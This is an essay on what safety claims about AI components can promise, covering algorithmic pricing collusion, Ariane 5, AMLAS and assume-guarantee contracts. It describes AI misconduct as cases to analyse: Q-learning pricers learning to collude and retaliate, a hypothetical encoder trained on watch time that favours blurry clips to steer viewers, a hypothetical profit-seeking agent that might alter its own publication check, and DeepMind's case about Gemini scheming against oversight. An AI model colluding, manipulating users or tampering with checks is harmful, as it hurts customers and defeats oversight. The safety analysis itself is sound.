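Controls can go in the agent or in the tool. An agent may know the user's goal and can refuse a harmful one, but that protection is lost if someone substitutes another agent. A tool can restrict its weights, inputs or callers, and those limits apply whichever agent calls it. However, the tool receives only a request, and the weights (1, 0) are the same whether the caller wants option A for a good reason or a bad one. An assume-guarantee contract, which states the conditions under which a component's promised behaviour holds, could at least record which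 callers and objectives the tool's safety tests covered.

For a calculator, that would be a waste of effort, because an agent can do arithmetic without one. The case is much stronger for a tool that gives an agent an ability it could not easily get elsewhere. How much a tool adds may also change as agents improve, because a better agent may need the tool less or may finally be able to use it well.

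## Several narrow optimisers acting on one another

Narrow programs can also affect one another without a general agent choosing the calls. They may be linked only by a public web page, where one seller's program reads a price and changes its own price, and another program then reads the new price and responds. Together they can produce results that neither would produce alone.

### A book priced at 23 million dollars

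In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, and the cheaper one cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes watching the prices rise and working out why.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price charged by a rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied the price by

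0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Eisen saw bordeebook charging $3,536,675.57. One more round would have raised that to about $4.49 million, and eight rounds to about $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that he recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. Under the old rules, bordeebook's price would have taken 51 rounds, or about seven weeks, to climb back to the peak.

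Both rules made some business sense. Eisen thought profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. He suspected bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, relying on its better customer ratings to justify a higher price. Neither rule was strictly an optimiser, because each just multiplied a number by a constant. An engineer inspecting either program would have found that it could change only one seller's price for one book.

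### When a loop amplifies

The gain of a step is how much its output changes for each unit of change in its input. Multiplying the gains all the way round a loop gives the loop gain. Suppose seller A charges a fixed amount a plus g times B's price, and seller B charges b plus h times A's price. If A's price is p, then after one round it becomes

p′ = a + gb + ghp

The loop gain is gh. If it is between −1 and 1, each round moves the price closer to a stable value, (a + gb)/(1 − gh). If it is greater than 1, any distance from that value grows without limit. If it is less than −1, the price swings up and down by growing amounts. The same arithmetic applies to a single model retrained on its own effects. For more complicated rules, the gain may vary with the price, so this test applies only to small changes around a particular price.

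A loop can amplify even when one of its gains is below 1, as profnath's was. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by 22%, the loop gain would have been 0.78 × 1.270589 ≈ 0.991, and both prices would have drifted slowly downwards. Whether bordeebook's rule led to absurd prices therefore depended on the multiplier in profnath's program.

A price cap would also have stopped the rise. If bordeebook had refused to charge more than $200, profnath's rule could not have set a price above $199.66.

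### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Sellers can also use programs that change their own rules according to the profit they earn. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated markets in which every firm used such a program. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each action in each situation.

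In the basic version, two firms each chose one of 15 prices in every period. A situation, s, consisted of both firms' previous prices, so each program's table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging a price a and earning a profit π, the program updated one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets the speed of learning, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available then. δ, set to 0.95, determines how much the next period's value counts compared with the current profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to those with the highest estimated value. They could see each other's past prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

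Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is the profit the firms would make as a single monopoly. Two firms averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. In the main experiment, they reached 85%, compared with 64% for three firms and 56% for four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high because the programs had failed to learn to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In one common case, both programs were charging 1.78 before the forced cut, and the other program responded by lowering its price to about 1.54. The program that cut first lost 3–4% of its long-run profit on average. Retaliation made price cuts unprofitable in more than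 95% of cases.

The incentive follows the path

own price → rival's next price → own later profit

When Calvano and colleagues weakened this path by lowering the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not retaliate. The rival's price is therefore in each program's optimisation scope, even though each program can set only its own price.

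### Whether this would happen in a real market

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if each period lasted an hour. Learning is slow partly because a program cannot learn to expect retaliation while its rival is still choosing prices at random. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that a real firm would lose money during such long experiments, and that the trained programs seem easy to fool.

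Firms could do most of the training in a simulator. Calvano and colleagues tested how well the results would carry over by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The new pairs then recovered most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

Newer algorithms also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used neural networks, which can apply what they learn from one price to similar prices. His programs could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if each period lasts an hour. But retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of simulations. In the rest, the cut typically gained a firm only a few hundredths of a percent. The faster learning answers part of the objection about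 time, though many markets would change a lot in six years. Frick also kept the same simplified market, with fixed costs and no new competitors.

The choice of algorithm matters too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs did not collude if they explored enough, and other work in which collusion broke down when trained programs moved to a different market. It found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. According to figures cited in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), 27% of companies that supply automatic repricing say their algorithms learn by themselves, but this does not show which method the algorithms use.

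Some economists also doubt that the programs are colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute the high prices to poor exploration. Calvano and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain this way, because the programs retaliated and, in about half of the sessions, each had found a best response to the other. Customers would pay more under either explanation, but better exploration would fix the problem only if the programs had failed to learn.

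### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, who studied German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain in an article with the same title how they identified likely users. They looked for sudden changes in four measures:

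- how many times a day a station changed its prices
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the oil price
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as a user if at least two measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, the team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would adopt it. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters might encourage adoption for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station.

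Adopting the software raised margins by roughly 15%, but not at stations with no local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. Other figures circulate because an earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors reported increases of 9% in competitive markets and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software.

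This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only improved demand predictions, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, stations were also more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with one of their own. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations, but it could also be ordinary price matching.

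The team could not see which software each station used, so some competitors may have shared a supplier. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

### What the lawsuits are about

Recent lawsuits mostly concern shared pricing providers. An article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025) lists US cases involving rented housing (RealPage and Yardi), hotels (Cendyn and Caesars) and payments by health insurers (MultiPlan). The plaintiffs allege that competitors gave private data to a shared provider and accepted the prices it recommended. If so, one provider influenced many prices at once, and the companies' decisions to share data and follow its advice would be part of the evidence.

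The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations had no shared provider and no agreement. Clark and Ershov write that competition law in most countries does not prohibit a firm from adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices then rise. They suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets and flag any that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high. But the results with new rivals show that a program might look competitive when tested against the wrong opponent and then behave differently with the rivals it meets in practice.

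### What a claim about one seller leaves out

A seller might claim that its program can change only the price of its own product, is scored only on the seller's profit and never communicates with competitors. That could be true of every program in the simulations, and prices would still be well above the competitive level. The claim describes the program's outputs and score, but the effect of its price on the market depends on how the other sellers respond.

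| What to find out about the other sellers | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|
| How their prices respond to this seller's price | Whether the loop amplifies |
| Whether their programs learn, and how much later profit counts | Whether high prices can become stable |
| How quickly they notice and answer a price cut | How long a seller can profit from undercutting |
| Whether they share data or a supplier | Whether one program influences several prices |

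Differences between pricing programs can make collusion harder or easier, depending on how the programs differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), which studies pricing agents built on language models, finds that differences in patience make collusion harder to sustain, because the less patient agent has more to gain by cutting its price now. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, differences in the firms' costs reduced the profit gain only modestly, from 85% to 71% in the most extreme case.

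A seller can make some promises without knowing anything about its competitors. For example, it can cap its own price, which would have been enough to prevent the worst of the book-price loop. A cap would not necessarily prevent collusion, because the simulated programs already had one and still learned to charge high prices below it. The highest of their 15 prices was only slightly above the monopoly price.

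### Could general capability come from a group of specialists?

The pricing studies show that a group of programs can produce an outcome that nobody built into any of them. Some researchers think general intelligence could arise from a group as well. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) raised the possibility that a system of specialised tools might behave as an agent even if none of its parts did. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues develop a related idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform, and they argue that it may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is generally capable alone.

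Tomašev and colleagues start from the uneven abilities of current AI systems, which may solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. Using the most powerful model for every task is also expensive, so businesses have a reason to buy cheaper specialists. Shared communication standards let these agents find one another and pass work along. For a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them, and a fourth could assign the work and write the summary. As more specialists joined, the network could cover more kinds of task. The researchers think this might happen without a central coordinator, and that nobody might notice at first.

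Several of the things this argument describes already exist, including specialised agents, communication standards and multi-agent systems. But the financial report is an illustration, not an experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns a future network. They do not report a network that has reached general capability. The pricing studies don't show one either, because keeping a price high is a very narrow achievement. The agents in the hypothesis are also mostly more flexible than a pricing program, so even if the hypothesis were correct, it would not show that very narrow programs can combine in the same way.

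Single models have also improved since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put the length of task that Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time at 16 hours or more. One model might therefore become generally capable before any network does, although specialists would still be the better choice for many jobs if the argument about cost holds.

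Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough kinds of task to count as general. A fair test would give the strongest member the same tools, time and computing power as the whole network. Otherwise the network might do better just because it had more resources. The test would also need to record any human help, since the hypothesis allows a network to hire people for tasks its agents cannot do.

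## What a safety claim about a component can and cannot promise

The maker of a pricing program rarely knows which rivals the program will face. Engineers who make parts for cars and rockets have a similar problem, because they may finish a part before anybody decides where to use it. They can still promise that the part will behave in a stated way as long as its surroundings meet stated conditions.

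### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract puts this promise in a fixed form. It consists of an assumption A about the surroundings and a guarantee G about the component. A component satisfies the contract if

in every environment that meets A, the component delivers G

The contract does not cover an environment that violates A. The component may still work there, but its maker has given no reason to expect it to.

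Suppose an ambulance service connects its dispatch program to the route planner. The planner guarantees travel times accurate to within three minutes if drivers keep to the speed limit. The dispatch program guarantees a sensible choice of crew if it receives accurate travel times for ambulances. Ambulances on emergency calls break the speed limit, so the planner's times may be wrong. The dispatch program may then send the wrong crew, even though each program can still satisfy its own contract.

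Anyone who joins two components therefore has two things to prove. If B is everything the engineer knows about the rest of the system, then

- B and G₂ together must imply A₁
- B and G₁ together must imply A₂

In words, each component's assumptions must follow from the other's guarantee and the known facts about the surroundings.

These proofs can be circular. Suppose two devices instantly copy their input to their output, so each satisfies the contract "if the input is 0, the output is 0". If an engineer wires them in a loop, each device's guarantee is what the other assumes. The contracts then don't prove that the outputs are 0, because both could stay at 1 without breaking either contract. The engineer can fix this by adding a delay. If both outputs start at 0 and each later output depends only on earlier inputs, then zeros at one step guarantee zeros at the next.

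### The first flight of Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded on its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that was practically the same as that on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

The software ran on the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement and sends the results to the computer that steers it. Ariane 5 carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Part of their software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown stopped in its last seconds. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two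 rockets would share software.

The failure then unfolded in about three seconds:

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, which drove up an internal value called the horizontal bias.
2. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the standby unit tried to convert this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
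3. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data.
5. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
6. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Aerodynamic forces tore off the boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

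The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that those values were either physically limited or far below the maximum. An example with invented numbers shows how this reasoning could be right for one rocket and wrong for another. If the value rises by 200 a second on Ariane 4, it reaches 8,000 after 40 seconds, about a quarter of the maximum. On a rocket where it rises five times as fast, it passes the maximum of 32,767 after 33 seconds.

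The missing assumption was that the horizontal bias would fit in 16 bits for as long as the alignment software ran. Ariane 4's trajectory guaranteed this, but Ariane 5's did not. The Inquiry Board found no sign that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

Two other assumptions turned a software error into the loss of the rocket:

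| Part of the design | Assumption behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment software | The horizontal bias fits in 16 bits | It exceeded the maximum |
| Shutdown after an error | Faults are random, so the other unit will still work | Both units ran the same software and stopped |
| Main computer | Data from the active unit describe the flight | Some of the data were diagnostic |

Testing each part separately did not reveal the problem. The project had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units would already have passed their own tests. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test that fed simulated Ariane 5 flight signals into the unit would have exposed the failure. The Board recommended finding every implicit assumption in the flight software and checking it against the equipment's limits. It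 also wrote that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, which is the assumption in an assume-guarantee contract.

A component's good performance in one aircraft has misled people about its safety in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in key ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

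### Parts developed before the car

Car suppliers often sell the same microcontroller or software module to several manufacturers. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context when its supplier develops it without a particular vehicle in mind. The process works roughly as follows:

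1. The supplier assumes a purpose for the part, a boundary around it and a design for the systems outside that boundary.
2. From these assumptions, it works out the safety requirements that a vehicle would probably place on the part.
3. It develops and tests the part against those requirements, and documents the assumptions for customers.
4. The manufacturer analyses the hazards of its own vehicle and works out what it really needs from the part.
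5. The manufacturer compares the two sets of requirements and checks every assumption. If something doesn't match, it has to change the vehicle, have the part changed or show that the difference does not affect safety.

Suppose a steering sensor reports its own faults within 20 milliseconds, and its supplier assumes that a car can tolerate a fault for 100 milliseconds. One manufacturer finds that its car can tolerate a fault for only 50 milliseconds, and its steering takes 40 milliseconds to respond to a warning. The total delay of 60 milliseconds is too long, even though the sensor works as its supplier promised.

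The standard mainly covers malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a function that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot recognise an unusual obstacle. Many effects of narrow optimisers belong in this second group. For example, a recommender that shifts opinions while maximising clicks is working as designed.

### AMLAS and the stop sign

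Learned components need extra work because nobody writes a full specification of how they should treat each input. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for such a component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the method for software that detects stop signs in images from a self-driving car's camera.

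1. **Scope.** Engineers start with the hazards of the whole car and decide what the detector must do. It must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames.
2. **Machine-learning requirements.** The team translates these into measures that it can test. One is a score of at least 0.90 for mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. The detector must keep this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
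3. **Data.** The team decides what the images must cover and checks them. Images from Germany contain signs that British roads do not have, so those have to go. There are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones.
4. **Training.** The team trains many candidate models, tests them and records the reasons for its choices.
5. **Verification.** The chosen model faces difficult images that its developers have not used, such as signs half hidden in fog. For some small changes to an image, a mathematical proof can supplement the tests.
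6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the car and test whether the car still meets its safety requirements.

The stages repeat when a later one exposes a problem. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians.

An AMLAS safety case for a component starts with a description of a particular system and its environment, unlike one for a safety element out of context. Its main claim is that the component meets the safety requirements that the system's engineers gave it, in that environment. AMLAS assumes that these are the right requirements and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. The same University of York programme wrote separate guidance for that safety case, called SACE. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety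 of autonomous systems* describes SACE as an eight-stage process that sits above AMLAS.

Someone who wants to put the finished detector in another vehicle has to check each condition that shaped its requirements:

| What to check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Camera and image processing | The test results may not apply to different images |
| Roads, signs and weather | The new route may include conditions outside the tested range |
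| Speed and braking | These determine how far away the car must detect a sign |
| Frame rate and the rule for combining frames | These determine how many missed frames the car can tolerate |
| Other sensors and human supervision | The original requirements may have relied on them to catch errors |

Braking shows why this list matters. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres a second, takes one second to react and slows by 4 metres per second every second. It covers 20 metres while reacting and 50 while braking, so it can stop within the 80 metres. A lorry with the same speed and reaction time that slows by only 2.5 metres per second every second needs 100 metres to stop. The detector could be equally accurate in both vehicles and still be inadequate for the lorry.

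The integrator cannot assume from the 95% figure that a second frame will correct a miss in the first. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the detector would miss a sign twice in a row only 0.25% of the time, but mud on a sign may hide it in every frame.

Hawkins and colleagues treat the amount of checking by an independent clinician as part of a cancer-screening program's environment. If a hospital later removes that check, the safety case no longer applies, even though the program is unchanged. They also say the safety requirements should account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

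AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. Hawkins and colleagues think its advice on requirements and data may also help with reinforcement learning. But Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

### Can safety be a property of a model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety can't be answered by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which is not in the model's input. The only way to guarantee that the model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write any emails.

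They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners. A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse across the hundreds of requests an account may have made, which gives it much more information than a single request would.

Their argument is mainly about misuse, though they think it also applies, less strongly, to accidents and some other failures. They accept exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer can still make a model refuse all nude images, though it will then refuse some harmless requests too. The model can follow that rule because it depends only on the content of the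 image.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

These positions differ less than the titles suggest. O'Keefe discusses where to put a safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly discuss what anyone can conclude from the model alone, and they say explicitly that testing and aligning models is useful. A better brake pad makes a car safer, but an engineer cannot certify the car by inspecting the pad. O'Keefe's point matters most when a developer releases a model for anyone to download. The developer cannot control later deployments, so it has to build in any safeguards before release, though users may be able to remove them.

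The argument from missing context is also weaker for some narrow models. A video encoder's setting has very few purposes, compared with the thousands that a language model's email can serve, so we can infer much more about the encoder's likely effects from a statement about its outputs. But a narrow output can still have serious consequences, as the U-2 program's radar decisions could in combat.

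Kroll and colleagues take the strongest position, arguing that claims about safe component performance are "merely technical artifice" without a context of use. One of their examples is a model that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, with the cost of a patient's healthcare as a stand-in for the severity of their illness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Such a model could predict costs perfectly and still direct care to the wrong people.

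Taken literally, their conclusion would make it hard to sell parts at all, since a supplier can't study every possible product. They still consider component testing necessary, though insufficient. An assume-guarantee contract partly meets their objection, because its assumptions, A, describe the contexts in which the promise applies. But it can't cover an assumption that nobody thought of, such as the reliance of Thompson's evolved circuit on unconnected cells.

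### Which claims survive a new use

No useful component is harmless in every environment. If a chess program can output at least two different moves, an engineer could connect one of them to a switch that cuts a hospital's power. A safety claim about consequences therefore always needs an assumption about what the output controls. Without that assumption, the claim can only be about what the component computes.

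| Claim | Does it survive a new use? |
|---|---|
| Every output is between 40°F and 50°F | Yes, if the software that enforces the range still runs unchanged |
| A sorting routine puts items in the correct order | Yes, if the rule for comparing items is consistent |
| A tool returns the option with the highest weighted total | Yes, but whoever sets the weights can determine which option that is |
| A detector finds stop signs in 95% of frames | Only if the new images resemble those in the tests |
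| Training did not reward changing people's opinions | Yes for that training run, but not for later retraining or selection among versions |
| The model does not influence people | No |

The safety claims that do hold for a component can still be very useful. A fixed output range holds whatever strategy the optimiser finds, because the limit does not depend on how it chose the output. The range also makes the integrator's job easier by leaving fewer outputs to consider. But it doesn't show that every value in it is safe. Cooling water at 50°F may be harmless in an office building, but many vaccines have to stay between about 36°F and 46°F, so the same program could ruin them if it set a refrigerator to 50°F.

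A claim that training did not reward influence is about the past, so a new deployment can't make it false. That claim may still be good evidence that the model has not learned to manipulate people.

The claim that a model does not influence people is different because it is about everyone who might act on the output. A cancer-survival model running on a researcher's old records affects no patient's treatment. If a hospital uses the same model to decide who receives radiotherapy, its predictions can affect who lives. The developer can still promise that the model returns only a probability and cannot send it anywhere else, but the hospital has to find out who reads that probability and what they do with it.

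## Rewriting a scope claim for the whole deployed system

A hospital that finds out who reads a survival model's predictions still has to combine that knowledge with what the developer knows about the model. One way is to rewrite the developer's scope claim to cover the whole deployed system, including the people who act on the predictions and any data that comes back from them. The new claim will be longer and will hold only until somebody changes something it describes.

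### The nine parts of a restated claim

*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) summarises a method for building safety cases. It defines claims as precise statements about a system and its environment, and lets authors mark some claims as assumptions. A scope claim of this kind needs nine parts, each with its own evidence.

| Part | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Configuration: the versions, settings and permissions covered | Release records, and a check that the running system matches them |
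| Observations and outputs | The interface code, and a search for channels that it leaves out |
| Authority: what happens to an output if nobody responds | A test that sends a bad output and records what happens |
| Who or what uses the output | Access logs, interviews and measurements of how often reviewers catch errors |
| Feedback paths | Records of which data go into training and into choices between versions |
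| Assumptions about the surroundings | Measurements before deployment, repeated during use |
| Variables that the system is selected to influence | A causal influence diagram, and a list of every score used in training, tuning and choosing versions |
| A bound on other effects | Limits that software or hardware enforces, and trials of the whole system |
| Changes that void the claim | A change log, and monitoring for changes that nobody announced |

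Engineers can check the first three parts mostly by inspecting and testing software. The parts about users and assumptions are harder to check because evidence about them can go out of date while the software stays the same. Reviewers may become careless, or a customer may find a new use for the output, and somebody then has to collect the evidence again.

The claim needs both a list of the selected variables and a bound on other effects, because harmful side effects can occur outside the list. The bound helps only if it limits those side effects.

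Even the configuration can be hard to keep constant. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on language models maintained by other companies, which may update them without the application owner having any control. The owner could ask the supplier for a version that won't change. Failing that, the owner could run a fixed set of tests every day and suspend the system if the results shift.

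### One video encoder and four claims

Suppose a video service runs the encoder that Mandhane and colleagues tested, which uses MuZero to choose a quantisation parameter (QP) for each frame. With some invented details about the service, the claim could read:

1. The claim covers the first version of the network, with frozen weights and no search, running inside one release of the libvpx encoder.
2. For each frame, the network receives measurements of the video, the results so far and a target bitrate, and it returns a QP from 0 to 255.
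3. The encoder applies every QP without review.
4. Viewers watch the finished clips for entertainment or general information.
5. No record of what viewers do goes into training or into choices between versions of the network.
6. Staff set each target between 256 and 768 kilobits per second (kbps), and new videos resemble those in the tests.
7. Training favoured accurate pixels and file sizes within the target, and nobody chose the network for any other effect.
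8. Compression may affect viewers in other ways, but the service publishes no clip with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) below 32 decibels (dB).
9. The claim lapses if anyone changes the network, its outputs, its score, the data used to choose between versions, who sets the targets, or what people use the clips for.

The eighth sentence is easy to enforce, because a program can measure every clip before publication. But PSNR measures pixel error, so a slideshow could pass with unreadable small print. That matters little for a holiday video, but if a hospital used the service to show staff how to set up a machine, the fourth sentence would be false and the 32 dB limit might be much too low.

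Each of the next three versions builds on the one before. In the table, a sentence fails if the change makes it false or makes it omit something it should cover.

| Sentence | More encoding decisions | Score based on watch time (hypothetical) | Agent sets targets and score (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Configuration | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 2. Observations and outputs | **Fails** | Holds | **Fails** |
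| 3. Authority | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |
| 4. Users of the output | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |
| 5. Feedback | Holds | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| 6. Assumptions | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |
| 7. Variables selected for | Holds | **Fails** | **Fails** |
| 8. Bound on other effects | Holds, but needs new tests | Holds for PSNR only | Holds only if the agent cannot change the check |
| 9. Changes that void the claim | Holds | Holds | **Fails** |

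The first sentence always fails because each change produces a different system. The other failures, in bold, show what is different about it.

#### More encoding decisions

Google DeepMind did extend the encoder in this way. Assuming that the score stayed the same, the new claim needs a new version number and a new second sentence:

> The network returns a QP for each frame, decides how to group the frames and chooses which frames the encoder uses as references.

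The other sentences can stay, because the extra outputs still affect only the compressed clip. The old test results have to be removed, because a bad reference frame damages the frames that depend on it, so the new network could make a short part of a clip much worse. Suppose 135 frames of a 150-frame clip score 40 dB and the other 15 score 20 dB. The clip passes a check on the average frame score, which is 38 dB, although half a second of it looks terrible. The service may also need to set a minimum score for each frame.

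#### A hypothetical score based on watch time

Now suppose the service retrains the network to maximise the total time that people spend watching. The inputs and outputs stay the same, but the fifth and seventh sentences fail. Their replacements could read:

> Training uses records of how long people watch. It favours longer total viewing and any change in viewers' behaviour that leads to it.

This score can favour a worse picture. Suppose viewers watch all five minutes of a sharp news clip and 40% then watch a ten-minute video, for an average total of 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 minutes. If the clip is blurry, they give up after two minutes, but 80% look for something else and watch the ten-minute video, for an average of 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 minutes. Training would favour the blurry version, even though the network receives no information about viewers. If the score counted only time spent on the clip,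 the sharp version would score higher, with five minutes against two.

The PSNR check still limits how much the network can blur a clip. At 32 dB, the picture may be good enough that nobody leaves, so the network might have little power to steer viewers. But the check doesn't measure what people watch or for how long. The service would need to run a randomised trial to measure the network's effects on both, and state a limit on those effects in the eighth sentence.

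The ninth sentence covered this case because it lists a new score among the changes that void the claim. It would also apply if the service kept two frozen networks and chose the one whose viewers watched longer.

#### A hypothetical agent in charge of the encoder

In the fourth version, the service tells a general agent to increase profits. The agent sets the target bitrate for every video and chooses the score for each round of retraining. The whole claim has to change:

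1. The claim covers the encoder and the agent, including the agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions.
2. The agent reads costs, revenue and viewing records, and it returns target bitrates and a training score. The network still returns the encoding decisions.
3. All of these take effect without review.
4. Viewers watch the clips, and the agent uses the encoder's results to choose its next settings.
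5. Costs, revenue and viewing records affect the agent's later choices and the network's training.
6. The agent has no tool or permission that lets it change the publication check or the limits on bitrate.
7. The system may favour any effect that increases profit, including effects on viewers and on the people who upload videos.
8. The service publishes no clip below 32 dB and rejects any target outside the range of 256 to 768 kbps.
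9. The claim also lapses if the agent gets a new model, instruction, tool or permission.

The seventh sentence now rules out very little. For example, the agent could give low targets to videos that earn little from advertising, and the encoder would compress each one as well as its target allowed. Most of the protection comes from the limits in the eighth sentence, which depend on the assumption in the sixth. If the agent can run code on the server that checks the clips, the service has to test whether the agent can alter the check.

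### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer does not intend. It said a model would need both situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans to do so, and its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

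Six reviewers examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026). They considered it more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a model, but they found no description of the system it covered. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffolding (the software that runs it as an agent), memory, tools and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable conditions for when it would stop applying.

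Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The reviewers' own model of the system had eleven components, including the language model, the people who assign and review work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the gateway to tools, the monitors and the logs.

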